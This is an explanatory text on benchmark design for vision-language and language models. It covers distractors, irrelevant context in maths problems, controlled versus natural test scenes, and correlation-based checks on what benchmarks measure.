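A distractor is an object, view or piece of text that is irrelevant to the answer but may mislead a model. Designers add distractors to make shortcuts fail. If a picture contains only a red mug, a model can answer "What colour is the mug?" by naming the only colour it detects. If the designer adds a blue bowl, the model also has to work out which object is which colour. Designers also use distractors to measure how well a model ignores irrelevant material, which is a useful skill because real photographs and documents often contain it.

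If every item in a benchmark has a distractor, we can't tell why a model answers "blue". It may be unable to match colours to objects, or it may match them well in simple pictures but badly in cluttered ones.

### The same question with and without the distractor

Suppose two models both score 60% on items with distractors. When the designer removes only the distractors, one scores 62% and the other 95%. The first mostly lacks the target skill, while the second has it but is easily distracted.

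This reasoning works only if the version without the distractor already requires the skill. The picture of the lone red mug doesn't, because a model can simply name the only colour it detects. A lower score with the blue bowl might therefore only mean that this shortcut has stopped working. Adding a red bowl instead would help to test whether clutter causes the drop, because it makes the picture just as cluttered but leaves the shortcut available. If the score falls with the blue bowl and not with the red one, clutter is not the cause.

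Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Question*, tested models on 9,052 multiple-choice questions from five sources, including CLEVR and CV-Bench. Each question can be answered from a single picture. They asked each question with that picture alone, then with one, two, three or five irrelevant pictures added, keeping the wording, options and correct answer the same. Across three open-weight models, average accuracy fell by 3.7 points with one irrelevant picture and by 13.3 points with five.

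Extra pictures also make the input longer, as the extra scenes in CVT-Bench did. To measure the effect of length, Huynh and colleagues replaced the irrelevant pictures with black ones of the same size. Five black pictures lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, so about three-quarters of the 13.3-point loss came from what the irrelevant pictures showed.

A model could lose those points by using the wrong picture or by answering badly about the right one. Naming the relevant picture in the prompt recovered only 2.3 of the 13.1 points that Qwen2.5-VL lost with five distractors. But when Huynh and colleagues removed the other pictures after the model had picked the right one, its accuracy recovered fully. Qwen2.5-VL could usually identify the relevant picture, but the others still interfered with its answer. LLaVA-OneVision had more trouble finding the relevant picture. On the CLEVR questions with five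 distractors, it picked the right one 29.8% of the time, compared with 99.4% for Qwen2.5-VL and 16.7% for guessing.

### Same Space or Not

*Same Space or Not* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses distractors to block a shortcut in a test of cross-view integration. Each of its 1,000 items has four views of a computer-generated room, three from before an edit and one from after, and the model must pick the edited view. With only two views, a model could notice a conflict but not tell which view had been edited.

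A model could take the obvious shortcut of picking the view that looks different from the rest. To prevent this, many items include an unchanged view that looks different only because of the camera's position. In one item, views B and D show a basketball, while A and C do not. View A is the edited view, because it shows the spot where the ball should be and the spot is empty. View C is a distractor, because the ball's spot is outside the picture.

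There are six kinds of edit. An edit can swap two objects, mirror the whole room, or make one object move, turn, disappear or change in a detail such as its colour. The table gives accuracy for people, for GPT-6 Astra Pro (the best model tested) and for the other five models. Chance is 25%.

| Edit | People (%) | Astra Pro (%) | Astra Pro, valid reason required (%) | Other models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
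| Swap | 97.0 | 92.1 | 85.1 | 22.8–58.4 |
| Detail | 97.0 | 83.2 | 78.2 | 15.8–56.4 |
| Mirror | 95.0 | 64.4 | 56.4 | 19.8–24.8 |
| Delete | 98.0 | 61.4 | 57.4 | 22.8–42.6 |
| Move | 71.6 | 27.2 | 20.4 | 12.0–16.0 |
| Rotate | 76.0 | 7.2 | 5.2 | 5.2–9.5 |
| All | 83.3 | 39.7 | 34.9 | 14.3–24.2 |

### Scores below chance

The other five models all scored below the 25% expected from random guessing, and every model scored below 10% on rotated objects. Models can score below chance because a good distractor attracts wrong answers. Suppose a model can't solve any of the rotation items, picks the distractor 80% of the time and splits its remaining choices evenly among the other three views. It will pick the edited view only 6.7% of the time.

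An early study of 100 items supports this explanation. When the items had no designed distractor, the models spread their errors roughly evenly over the three unchanged views. When one of those views was a designed distractor, its share of the errors was more than 30 percentage points higher than the share of either of the other two.

Cao and colleagues also tested the shortcut directly by having 17 image encoders, including versions of CLIP, pick the view least similar to the other three. The encoders scored between 16.9% and 21.7%, so choosing the odd-looking view doesn't work. On swaps, they scored only 5.0% to 9.9%. The odd-looking view is so rarely the answer there that a model could rule it out, guess among the other three and score 30% to 32%. This is a small advantage over the 25% expected from guessing among all four, but it shows that a distractor can itself provide a clue if it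 is too reliable.

### Replacing the distractor with a clear view

A wrong answer on these items could mean that the model missed the change, or that it detected a conflict but attributed it to the wrong view. To distinguish these two failures, Cao and colleagues replaced each distractor in the early items with a clear frontal view of the unchanged room. They did this for four kinds of edit, keeping the edit, the edited view and the other two views the same.

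Astra Pro then scored 100% on deletions and swaps and nearly 100% on details. Four of the other models scored at least 80% on all three. On moved objects, Astra Pro rose from below 30% to above 60%, and every other model at least doubled its score. So the models can recognise most of these changes when a view shows them directly, and much of their difficulty comes from working out which view is wrong from less direct evidence. Moved objects are a partial exception, since Astra Pro still missed many of them.

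The replacement both removes the distractor and adds a direct reference, so the experiment can't show how many points the distractor alone took off the score. A designer could measure this by keeping the distractor and adding that reference as a fifth picture, or by replacing the distractor with an ordinary view that neither misleads nor gives the answer away. Cao and colleagues don't report a matched version of the final 1,000 items, so the same uncertainty applies to the 39.7%.

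### Requiring a valid reason

A model can pick the edited view for a bad reason, such as a supposed change in an object that never changed, so Cao and colleagues also scored the explanations. They counted a correct choice as a "True solve" only if the model cited real, visible evidence that justified it. Copies of Claude Opus 5 screened the explanations, and a person made the final decision on each one.

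The six models made 1,368 correct choices, of which 404 (29.5%) failed this test because the model invented a change or gave too vague an explanation. Astra Pro's score fell relatively little, from 39.7% to 34.9%. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest accuracy on rotated objects, 9.5%, but gave a valid reason for only 1.2% of the items. The human score of 83.3% did not require a valid explanation, so the fair comparison is with Astra Pro's 39.7%.

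The textbook correction for guessing doesn't work here. It assumes that a model without the skill still gets 25% of the items right, so it subtracts too much when distractors pull guesses away from the right answer. It lowers Astra Pro's score from 39.7% to about 20%, but the explanations show that the model solved 34.9% of the items with valid reasons.

### Supplying the camera positions

To compare the views, a model has to work out where each camera stood. Cao and colleagues tested how much this matters by using Astra Pro on 100 questions. It had originally answered 24% of them correctly, but that is a poor baseline because the researchers deliberately chose many questions it had got wrong. At its usual accuracy for each kind of edit, it would have scored about 54% on the same mixture, so it would probably have scored higher on a second attempt even with the same prompt.

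Two new runs allow a fairer comparison because both included the same advice on how to compare views. Astra Pro scored 40% with the advice alone and 61% when it also received each camera's position, direction and lens settings. When answers also needed a valid reason, the scores were 23% and 48%. The largest gains were on moved objects, from 4 to 14 right out of 20, and on deleted objects, from 3 to 9 out of 12. On swaps, the score fell from 14 to 12 out of 18. When the model had to build its own 3D reconstruction of the room instead, it also got 9 of the 12 deletions right, but only 3 of the 20 moved objects. Exact camera positions therefore seem especially important for judging whether an object has moved, while other kinds of help can be just as useful for detecting deletions.

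Training on the task also raised scores, but the gains were fragile. After Qwen2.5-VL-7B was trained on 700 items with written explanations, its accuracy on new rooms rose from 21.9% to 41.8%. When Cao and colleagues presented the views of each item in four orders, the model answered only 11.9% of the items correctly in all four.

### Irrelevant sentences in maths problems

Researchers have studied irrelevant text for longer than irrelevant views, mostly with school maths. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark called GSM-IC from 100 GSM8K problems. They made many versions of each problem, adding one irrelevant sentence to each version, and checked by hand that the answer stayed the same. In one problem, the question is how many more tickets someone needs for the rides at a fair, and the added sentence gives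 the distance her neighbour travels to the bus station.

Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, solved 95% of the original problems when prompted to reason step by step, and 72.4% of the versions with an extra sentence. It solved only 6 of the 100 problems with every extra sentence that Shi and colleagues tried. It solved 63.1% of the versions where the extra sentence was on the same topic as the problem, and 80.7% where it was unrelated. Some of the overall drop may not be due to distraction. Shi and colleagues had picked problems that at least one of their prompting methods could already solve, so any small rewording would probably have lowered the score a little.

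Telling the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" raised its accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%. School problems rarely include useless facts, so distractors may have lowered accuracy partly because the model made the sensible assumption that every fact mattered. Designers should include the instruction if they want to measure reasoning, but omit it and report the omission if they want to measure whether models notice irrelevant facts unprompted.

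Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made the irrelevant material harder to recognize. Their "no-op" items contain a clause that seems to matter but doesn't affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. On problems made from the same kind of template, GPT-4o scored 94.9% without such a clause and 63.1% with one, while o1-preview scored 92.7% without and 77.4% with.

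Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. The kiwi item is good evidence of a mistake, but some other items are less clear. One asks how much more the loaves in an order cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The donation doesn't change the official answer, but a reader could reasonably think the question is about the food that remains. The study doesn't include people's scores on the same items, which would show how much this ambiguity matters.

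*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) re-examined another part of GSM-Symbolic, in which only the names and numbers change. It found a statistically significant change in accuracy for 8 of 20 models, and also found that the new problems contained larger numbers than the originals. The analysis leaves out the no-op items, where the drops are much bigger, but it shows that a matched version can differ from the original in ways the designer didn't intend.

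### Newer models and irrelevant text

Irrelevant text still lowered the scores of models from 2025. *BanglaMATH* (2025), a set of school problems in Bengali, reports that the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 fell by about 20% when each problem had two irrelevant details. *DAGGER* (2026), which also uses Bengali problems, found that models trained to reason at length lost 14.2 to 19.9 points. These models also used about five times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as ordinary models. The most harmful details gave quantities for another person or thing in the problem.

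How much distractors lower a model's score depends heavily on the task. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) ran 11 existing datasets with no added text and with each of three additions: a random document, an unrelated chat history, and a passage written to resemble the question. On AIME25, which consists of competition maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.7% with no added text and between 81.3% and 83.3% with any of the three additions. On MuSiQue, where a model must combine facts from several documents, Gemini scored 87.3% with no added text, about 85% with random documents or chats, and 37.4% with passages written to resemble the question.

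That last drop may not measure distraction alone, because a language model wrote the look-alike passages from the questions, and a passage that resembles the real evidence may contradict it. The tested model then has to decide which source to trust, which is a different skill from ignoring something irrelevant. Generating the problem from a known structure avoids this uncertainty. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built each maths problem from a graph of quantities, so they could add quantities that were provably not needed for the answer. The additions made models choose wrong steps and make more arithmetic errors.

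### More irrelevant objects in the same picture

In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) varied the number of irrelevant objects in a picture while keeping the question fixed. They started with 4,050 photographs that each show one prominent object and used an image generator to add one to four others. The question was which of nine categories, such as dog, fish or vehicle, best describes the main object.

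Accuracy fell as Bae and colleagues added more objects that suggest a wrong category, such as a birdcage and a feather beside a vehicle. It stayed roughly stable as they added unrelated objects, such as an umbrella or a clock, or objects that suggest the right category. The number of objects alone therefore doesn't explain the errors. In a separate test with pasted-in objects, R1-OneVision's accuracy also fell with distractor size, from 92.9% with small distractors to 88.3% with large ones.

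Comparing one added object with four is sounder than comparing none with one, because adding the first object also changes the resolution. The original photographs are 224 pixels a side, and all the edited ones are 1,024. Bae and colleagues found in another experiment that resolution affects accuracy on these pictures.

An added object can also make the question ambiguous. In one picture, a ray (a flat fish) appears beside a tyre, and Qwen3-VL answered "vehicle" because the tyre was more prominent. The answer key lists "fish" because the fish was in the picture before the tyre was added, but someone who sees only the edited picture might reasonably call the tyre the main object. Asking "Which animal is in the picture?" would remove the ambiguity, but it would also rule out "vehicle" as an answer.

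### Checking that the item is still fair

Bae and colleagues had people inspect the edited pictures and regenerated those in which the original object had vanished or a new one covered it. This catches damage to the picture, but a reviewer who knows the intended answer can easily overlook a second reasonable one. *Same Space or Not* has a better procedure. After one reviewer had inspected an item with the answer key, another who had never seen it chose a view and wrote down the evidence before looking at the key, then checked whether any other view could also be correct. Items were also checked for shortcuts, such as listing the objects in each view. Cao and colleagues also required the edited view and at least two unchanged ones to show usable evidence, so that a distractor could not hide the answer.

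Ten people who had no part in the design then took the finished test, but only one person answered each item. They scored 83.3%, so most items are solvable. The score doesn't show whether the remaining errors were careless or came from items that nearly everyone would get wrong. Having several people answer each item, with and without its distractor, would distinguish these cases. If people get an item wrong only with the distractor, the designer can show them the intended answer and ask whether they accept it. The item is hard if they accept the answer and probably ambiguous if they dispute it.

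A distractor can also help a model answer. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) gives the example of asking a language model to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of". The model's top suggestions included "love" and "football". After an irrelevant sentence about Russian being the main language of Russia, they shifted to words such as "Spanish". The added sentence doesn't contain the answer, but it shows what kind of answer is expected. Lee and colleagues filtered out distractors that helped in this way, which removed 2.7% of their data.

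### Wrong options

The wrong options in a multiple-choice question need similar care because weak ones give the answer away, as the options-only attacks on video benchmarks showed. If a question asks where the wineglass is and only one option names a place in the picture, the model can answer correctly without finding the glass.

Stronger wrong options can change what the question tests. Suppose a sofa is 4 metres from a door. A rough sense of scale is enough to choose between 1, 4, 8 and 12 metres, but if the options are 3.8, 4.0, 4.2 and 4.4 metres, a model that judges distances well enough for most purposes will score near chance. In *Same Space or Not*, the distractor view is a strong wrong option, so replacing it made the choice easier as well as improving the evidence.

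A designer can ask the same question with weak wrong options, with strong wrong options and with no options at all. A model that gives the right distance in its own words but fails with the strong options can judge distance but has trouble with fine comparisons. Publishing how often models choose each wrong option also helps. If most errors fall on one option, the models are probably making a specific mistake, while an even spread looks more like guessing.

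## Controlled scenes compared with natural images and video

In a controlled test, the designer sets the factors that could affect the answer. A benchmark of generated rooms, for example, can show that a model counts chairs correctly when no shortcut would give the answer. Someone who wants to use the model in real homes also needs to know whether it can count chairs in ordinary photographs, where a coat may hide half of one. That requires a naturalistic test, built from scenes and questions as they occur in the world. Long before VLMs existed, researchers disagreed about how to combine the two kinds of test.

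### The case for control

To show that one factor caused a change in a model's answer, a researcher needs minimal pairs, which are images that differ only in that factor. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) give this reason for starting with simple generated pictures in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, their study of how VLMs link objects to positions. Natural photographs rarely come in such pairs.

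A program that draws a scene can also compute the answer key, which avoids the mistakes people make when labeling photographs. It can draw rare combinations too, such as a blue banana. If a benchmark's items leak into training data, the designer can generate new items with the same properties.

TimeBlind's filmed pairs isolate one difference at a time in real scenes, so *Auto-Comp* (Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki, 2026) goes too far in saying that the noise in real photographs makes it "impossible" to isolate a specific failure of reasoning. But filming pairs is slow, and nobody can film every combination a designer might want.

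### The case for natural material

The perception psychologist Egon Brunswik made the most thorough argument for natural material in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (1956). He objected that psychologists sampled people carefully so that they could generalise to other people, but chose their stimuli for convenience and generalised to other situations anyway. He called this habit a "double standard", and *Keep it real*, a more recent defence of naturalistic experiments, repeats the term.

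In one of Brunswik's studies, 25 judges rated the personalities of 46 people from photographs. A researcher can ask whether the results would hold for new judges rating the same photographs, or for the same judges rating photographs of new people. Adding judges helps answer only the first question. Similarly, testing 50 more models on one set of generated rooms does not show whether the results would hold for other rooms.

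Brunswik's alternative was representative design, in which the researcher samples situations from the environment that the conclusions are about. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) describes his 1944 attempt. Over four weeks, an experimenter stopped a student at 180 random moments in her day, asked her to estimate the size of whatever object she was looking at, and then measured the object.

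Brunswik also thought that controlled experiments often failed to isolate the variable they were meant to isolate. If every object in an experiment is at the same distance, a larger object always makes a larger image on the retina, so the researcher can't tell whether the observer is judging the size of the object or the size of its image. Brunswik called such variables "tied". A benchmark with a fixed camera distance has the same flaw. A factorial design unties the variables, but it can produce scenes that don't exist, such as a refrigerator smaller than the mug beside it. A method of judging size that works well in real kitchens may fail in such scenes.

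*The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* applies the same argument to written test cases for evaluating symptom-checking apps. For example, older people have a higher risk of certain diseases. If the designer varies age independently of disease, this link disappears from the test cases, and people may make different decisions than they would in real life.

The main objection is that representative sampling is very hard. Brunswik himself called it "a formidable task in practice" and expected hybrids of the two designs to become more common. It is also unclear which population of situations to sample from, and Dhami and colleagues note that Brunswik conceded this weakness in his own study of size.

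A benchmark of real photographs can lack control over its scenes and still not represent any particular setting. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, point out that ImageNet, a huge set of labelled photographs, contains too many iconic views of single objects. A household robot's camera would capture few such views.

### The 2005 exchange in vision science

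Neuroscientists had a similar dispute about how to study vision. Felsen and Dan (2005), in *A natural approach to studying vision*, argued that natural stimuli are "vital" for understanding how the brain processes sensory input. Most existing ideas had come from studies using simple, adjustable patterns, and a growing number of researchers doubted that such patterns were enough.

*In praise of artifice* (Rust and Movshon, 2005), published in the same journal issue, defended artificial stimuli. Both sides wanted to explain natural vision but disagreed about how. Rust and Movshon's argument starts from the fact that the features of natural images are correlated in complicated ways. A neuron that fires when an animal sees a photograph of a branch may be responding to the edge of the branch or to some other feature that usually accompanies edges.

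They then reviewed research on the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive visual signals. The standard model of its neurons had needed five additions, such as an adjustment for contrast and an influence from the area around the part of the image that a neuron responds to. Researchers had discovered all five using artificial patterns rather than natural images. Models that failed to predict responses to natural scenes usually lacked these additions, so their failure wasn't evidence that natural scenes engage an unknown mechanism.

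Rust and Movshon still considered natural images important for testing a finished model, and they also accepted them for exploring brain areas about which little is known. If a model failed the test, researchers would have to return to artificial stimuli to find out what was missing.

Some later results support this order of work. Medical Xpress (2008) reported that a model Mante and colleagues had built from neurons' responses to striped patterns then predicted the neurons' responses to natural scenes. *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* warns that a large database of natural images can misrepresent basic visual effects such as masking, in which one pattern makes another harder to see. The researchers used artificial patterns to correct how a vision model handled masking, and the corrected model still did well on the database.

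The argument applies well to finding out why a VLM fails, but less well to deciding whether to use one. A shop that needs a model to read shelf labels can test it on its own shelves without knowing how it works. The two fields also differ in what they carry over from artificial to natural material. Mante and colleagues used a quantitative model to make predictions about scenes it had never been fitted to. With a benchmark score of 80% on generated rooms, we can't predict performance on photographs until someone compares the two.

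### When prior knowledge is a shortcut

Natural regularities help anyone who has to judge something quickly. Brunswik measured a cue's usefulness by its correlation with the property it indicates. *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* explains that he coined the term "ecological validity" for this correlation, although people now use it loosely to mean realism. *The Reality of "Real-Life" Neuroscience* describes a second correlation in his theory, called cue utilisation, between the cue and the observer's judgement. The two correlations can differ, because an observer may ignore a very informative cue or rely heavily on a poor one.

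As with VSI-Bench's size questions, a model can estimate a refrigerator's height from the typical height of refrigerators, without using the image. This is useful in a kitchen, but it is a shortcut on a test of how well a model measures from the image.

An invented example makes the conflict clearer. Ordinary refrigerators average 175 cm, with a standard deviation of 10 cm. Three models estimate their heights. One always answers 175. Another measures from the image, with a typical error of 20 cm. The third also measures from the image, equally well, but combines its measurement with the average. The best weight for the measurement is

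10² ÷ (10² + 20²) = 0.2,

so its answer is 0.2 × the measured height + 0.8 × 175. The table gives each model's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) on ordinary refrigerators, and on generated ones with heights spread evenly between 100 and 250 cm.

| | Ordinary refrigerators (cm) | Generated refrigerators (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers 175 | 10 | 43 |
| Measures only | 20 | 20 |
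| Measures and uses the average | 9 | 35 |

The naturalistic test ranks the model that ignores the visual input above the one that measures. This ranking is right for choosing a model to make estimates in ordinary kitchens, but misleading as evidence of measurement. The controlled test gives the model that ignores the visual input a low score, but it also gives a low score to the third model, which measures exactly as well as the second. A low score on unusual scenes therefore doesn't prove that a model can't measure. The model may be able to measure but give the measurement little weight, as it should in a normal kitchen.

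The designer can separate these cases by checking how the answers change with the true height. When the refrigerator is 10 cm taller, the first model's answer stays the same, the second's rises by 10 cm on average and the third's by 2 cm. Stating in the prompt that the heights may be unusual would also help, because a sensible model would then rely more on its measurement.

Benchmark designers have to decide what they want to claim about a model before they choose a test. To claim that it estimates heights well in homes, they need a sample of real homes, and prior knowledge is then part of the skill. If they want to claim that the model measures height from the image, they need to use heights that it can't predict from the type of object.

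### Adding control to real photographs

Several designs keep real photographs but control part of the test. GQA uses a program to generate questions about photographs, much as CLEVR does for computer-rendered scenes. But the program relies on people to list the objects, attributes and relations in each photograph, and they can leave things out. If an annotator lists only one of two cups on a shelf, the program will count one cup and mark the correct answer, two, as wrong.

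NLVR and NLVR2 instead use sentences written by people, and a model decides whether each sentence is true of the pictures it is shown. NLVR uses generated pictures of simple shapes, and Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj group it with CLEVR as a controlled construction. NLVR2 uses photographs, which are more varied but lack a complete record of each scene. The photographs also change what people write about, so a difference between a model's scores on the two benchmarks doesn't measure the effect of realistic pictures alone.

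Edited photographs, such as those in OneScene-Bench, keep their natural clutter but may contain traces of the editing. Staged scenes avoid this problem. What's Up, for example, uses photographs of real objects arranged by hand. However, *Synthetic Stimuli, Real Gains* (Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues, 2025) points out that the time and cost of arranging scenes limit the size of such a benchmark.

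### The same content in plain and realistic scenes

To measure how realism affects a score, a designer needs generated and real scenes with the same content. The 8-point gap between the two kinds of scene in CVT-Bench, for example, could come from differences in their content.

Auto-Comp makes two captioned images of each idea, such as a monitor to the left of a bicycle. In the plain version, a template supplies the caption and an image generator draws the objects on a white background. In the realistic version, a language model writes a more natural caption and the generator draws a full scene, such as a photography studio. Other models check that each picture contains the right objects with the right colours or positions, and people agreed with these checks at least 94% of the time.

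Most of the models Sbrolli and colleagues tested are dual encoders, which must match each picture to its caption. In the swap test, the wrong caption exchanges two colours or two objects, so chance is 50% when there are two objects. The table gives results for a large CLIP model and the largest SigLIP-2 model, first on all pictures that passed the checks and then only on ideas for which both versions passed.

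| | All: plain (%) | All: realistic (%) | Matched: plain (%) | Matched: realistic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, CLIP | 70.4 | 75.0 | 68.2 | 67.3 |
| Colours, SigLIP-2 | 74.0 | 75.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |
| Positions, CLIP | 58.3 | 70.9 | 60.8 | 70.2 |
| Positions, SigLIP-2 | 57.4 | 75.9 | 61.4 | 75.2 |

Realistic scenes clearly helped with positions. For colours, they appear to help when all the pictures are compared, but they lower the score slightly when both versions use the same ideas. The comparison of all the pictures is misleading because the checks removed different ideas from each version. Of 100,000 ideas for two coloured objects, 26,388 passed the checks in the plain version and 36,200 in the realistic one, but only 15,274 passed in both.

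The loss on colours was larger in a harder test, which adds wrong captions that repeat a colour or an object, such as "a red cube and a red sphere". SigLIP-2's score fell from 52.3% to 41.8% on matched ideas. Sbrolli and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the many other colours in realistic pictures. This is plausible, but the captions change too, so their wording could be part of the cause. Testing the realistic pictures with the plain captions would separate the two effects.

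Image generators are also least reliable for some of the rare combinations that a designer would want from them, which weakens one of the arguments for control. With three coloured objects, only about 1% of the ideas survived in both versions. Colours such as magenta and olive became scarce, as did scenes with one object under another, because the generator often drew them wrongly. A program that places 3D models, as CLEVR's does, can produce any combination, but its pictures look less like photographs.

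### Real and generated pictures of the same facts

In *BLEnD-Vis*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared generated pictures with photographs. Their benchmark tests everyday cultural knowledge from 16 regions. A typical item shows a food and asks which region it is associated with. For 100 facts, they generated one set of pictures with Gemini 2.0 Flash and another with the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, and had annotators find matching photographs on the web.

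| | Photographs (%) | Newer generated (%) | Older generated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 83 | 81 | 63 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 78 | 76 | 55 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 68 | 67 | 47 |
| Average | 76.3 | 74.7 | 55.0 |

The older pictures lowered the average by 21.3 points and the newer ones by 1.7. Tan and colleagues conclude that the newer pictures are a valid substitute for photographs in their benchmark. The newer generator is convincingly better than the older one, so a finding about "generated images" can become outdated within a year or so. It is less certain that the newer pictures are nearly equivalent to photographs. Each percentage point is one question, and a small net change can result from many answers changing in both directions. If a model's result differed on ten of the 100 questions, the margin of error on the gap would be about six points either way.

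Equal scores also don't show that the models used the same evidence. Tan and colleagues named the region in the image generator's prompt, and the region is the answer to the question. The generator may therefore have added typical scenery or tableware that reveals it. Across the full benchmark, twelve models averaged 69.8% with the picture and 52.0% when the question named the item in words instead. Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to extra cultural cues in the pictures. Photographs can contain such cues too. Showing models only the background of each picture would measure how much these cues matter.

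The photographs were not a representative sample in Brunswik's sense either, because the annotators chose the ones that best showed each item. A tourist's blurred picture of a half-eaten meal would be a harder test. Tan and colleagues also warn that generated pictures may "flatten" cultural detail by showing a generic version of an item instead of a regional one.

The three models ranked in the same order on every set, even the older pictures. A designer who used the older pictures would have badly underestimated all three models but still ranked them correctly. The models were far enough apart to be easy to rank, though, and closer ones might have changed places.

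### From generated scenes to photographs

Rizzoli and colleagues tested whether training on controlled scenes improves performance on real ones. They fine-tuned five models to say which of nine regions of a picture, from top left to bottom right, contains an object. The training set had 1,296 generated pictures, each showing one simple shape on a black background, with every position equally common. They tested the models on new generated pictures and on 8,548 questions about photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the models on 1,296 COCO questions balanced by position and type of object.

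| | Generated test: before → after generated training (%) | Photographs: before → after generated training (%) | Photographs: after balanced COCO training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 42 → 100 | 30 → 43 | 67 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 67 → 100 | 45 → 65 | 64 |
| Molmo | 62 → 96 | 37 → 58 | 45 |
| Qwen2-VL | 61 → 99 | 39 → 60 | 61 |
| CLIP | 12 → 100 | 22 → 22 | 36 |

Four of the models improved by 13 to 21 points on photographs after training only on shapes, so some of what they learned transferred. CLIP learned the generated task perfectly but did not improve on photographs.

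Rizzoli and colleagues emphasise that training on generated pictures beat training on the full set of about 161,000 COCO questions. That result is less impressive because some models stopped working properly after training on the full set. LLaVA-NeXT, for example, began to return empty answers. The balanced COCO set is a fairer comparison. Training on it worked better than training on generated pictures for two of the five models, worse for Molmo and about equally well for the other two. This suggests that balance mattered more than whether the pictures were generated.

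Before training, the five models ranked in almost the same order on the generated test as on the photographs. After training, all five scored at least 96% on the generated test, but their scores on photographs ranged from 22% to 65%. A model's controlled score therefore did little to predict its performance on photographs once it had trained on the same kind of scene. Some of the remaining errors may come from the questions, since a person in a photograph can extend across several of the nine regions. The study covers only one task and models with no more than about 8 billion parameters.

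In controlled pictures, Cui and colleagues found that VLMs get information about position mainly from the component that processes the image, and that this information is spread across the background as well as the objects. If the same is true of photographs, strengthening that information should correct some mistakes. They tried this on 2,687 COCO photographs and corrected up to 55% of the wrong answers. This closely follows Rust and Movshon's advice, because they used controlled pictures to identify a mechanism and then tested a prediction about it on photographs.

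These studies connect generated pictures with photographs, but answering questions about photographs is still a test, not a real task. None of them measured whether models that score higher on controlled scenes make fewer mistakes in real tasks, such as helping a robot fetch the correct cup. To find out, a researcher would have to run the same models on both the controlled test and the real task, using situations from the intended setting.

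The table compares the main designs. A designer who needs both to explain a model's results and to forecast its performance in the intended setting can combine a generated test with a smaller sample from that setting.

| Kind of test | What a good result supports | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated scenes | The model can do the task when known shortcuts fail | Building and checking a generator | Variety that nobody programmed |
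| Programmed questions about photographs | The model can answer structured questions about real scenes | Detailed annotation of every photograph | Anything the annotators left out |
| Edited or staged photographs | The model can detect a particular difference in a real scene | Editing or staging each scene, then checking it | Differences that are hard to edit or stage |
| Matched plain and realistic versions | The model keeps its skill in realistic surroundings | Making each item twice and discarding those that fail either way | Content that the generator can't draw in both forms |
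| Collected photographs and video | The model does well on material of that kind | Collecting and labelling, and replacing items that leak | Which cue or skill produced the answer |
| Sample of situations from the intended use | The model is likely to do well in that use | Defining the situations, sampling them and establishing the correct answers | Why the model fails, and how it would do elsewhere |

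## Correlations across models and comparisons with people

If two benchmarks measure the same skill, they should rank models in roughly the same order, whether their scenes are generated or photographed. If they measure different skills, their rankings should agree less. Psychologists call these two patterns convergent validity and discriminant validity. Checking for them requires only the scores of many models on several benchmarks. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

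### A grid of skills and formats

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring each of several skills with each of several methods, to separate the effect of the skill from that of the method. This table shows invented correlations between tests of counting objects and judging directions, each in two answer formats.

| | Counting, multiple choice | Counting, free response | Directions, multiple choice |
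|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, free response | 0.35 | | |
| Directions, multiple choice | 0.80 | 0.25 | |
| Directions, free response | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

Tests of different skills correlate at 0.80 or 0.75 when they share a format, and at 0.25 when they don't. The two counting tests, which differ in format, correlate at only 0.35, and the two direction tests at 0.40, though these would be the highest correlations if skill drove the scores. Sharing a format adds about 0.5 to a correlation, compared with only about 0.1 for sharing a skill. A designer who had only the multiple-choice tests might conclude from the 0.80 correlation that counting and judging directions are one skill, when some models may just be better at ruling out implausible options.

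Noise also lowers correlations. Suppose each test has a reliability of 0.6, meaning that two equivalent versions would correlate at 0.6. Two tests of the same skill will then correlate at only about √(0.6 × 0.6) = 0.6. A low correlation between two short or very hard benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that they measure different skills.

### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for these patterns in the answers of 53 models to 56 benchmarks. They started from two collections of tests for language models, so their results apply only indirectly to visual benchmarks. Seventeen of the benchmarks test capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 test aspects of safety such as refusing harmful requests.

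Nobody has built a test of every skill in every format, so Desai and colleagues grouped existing benchmarks by what their designers claimed to measure, then compared correlations within and between groups. They dropped four benchmarks that hardly separated the best model from the median one and four whose rankings seemed to depend on output formatting.

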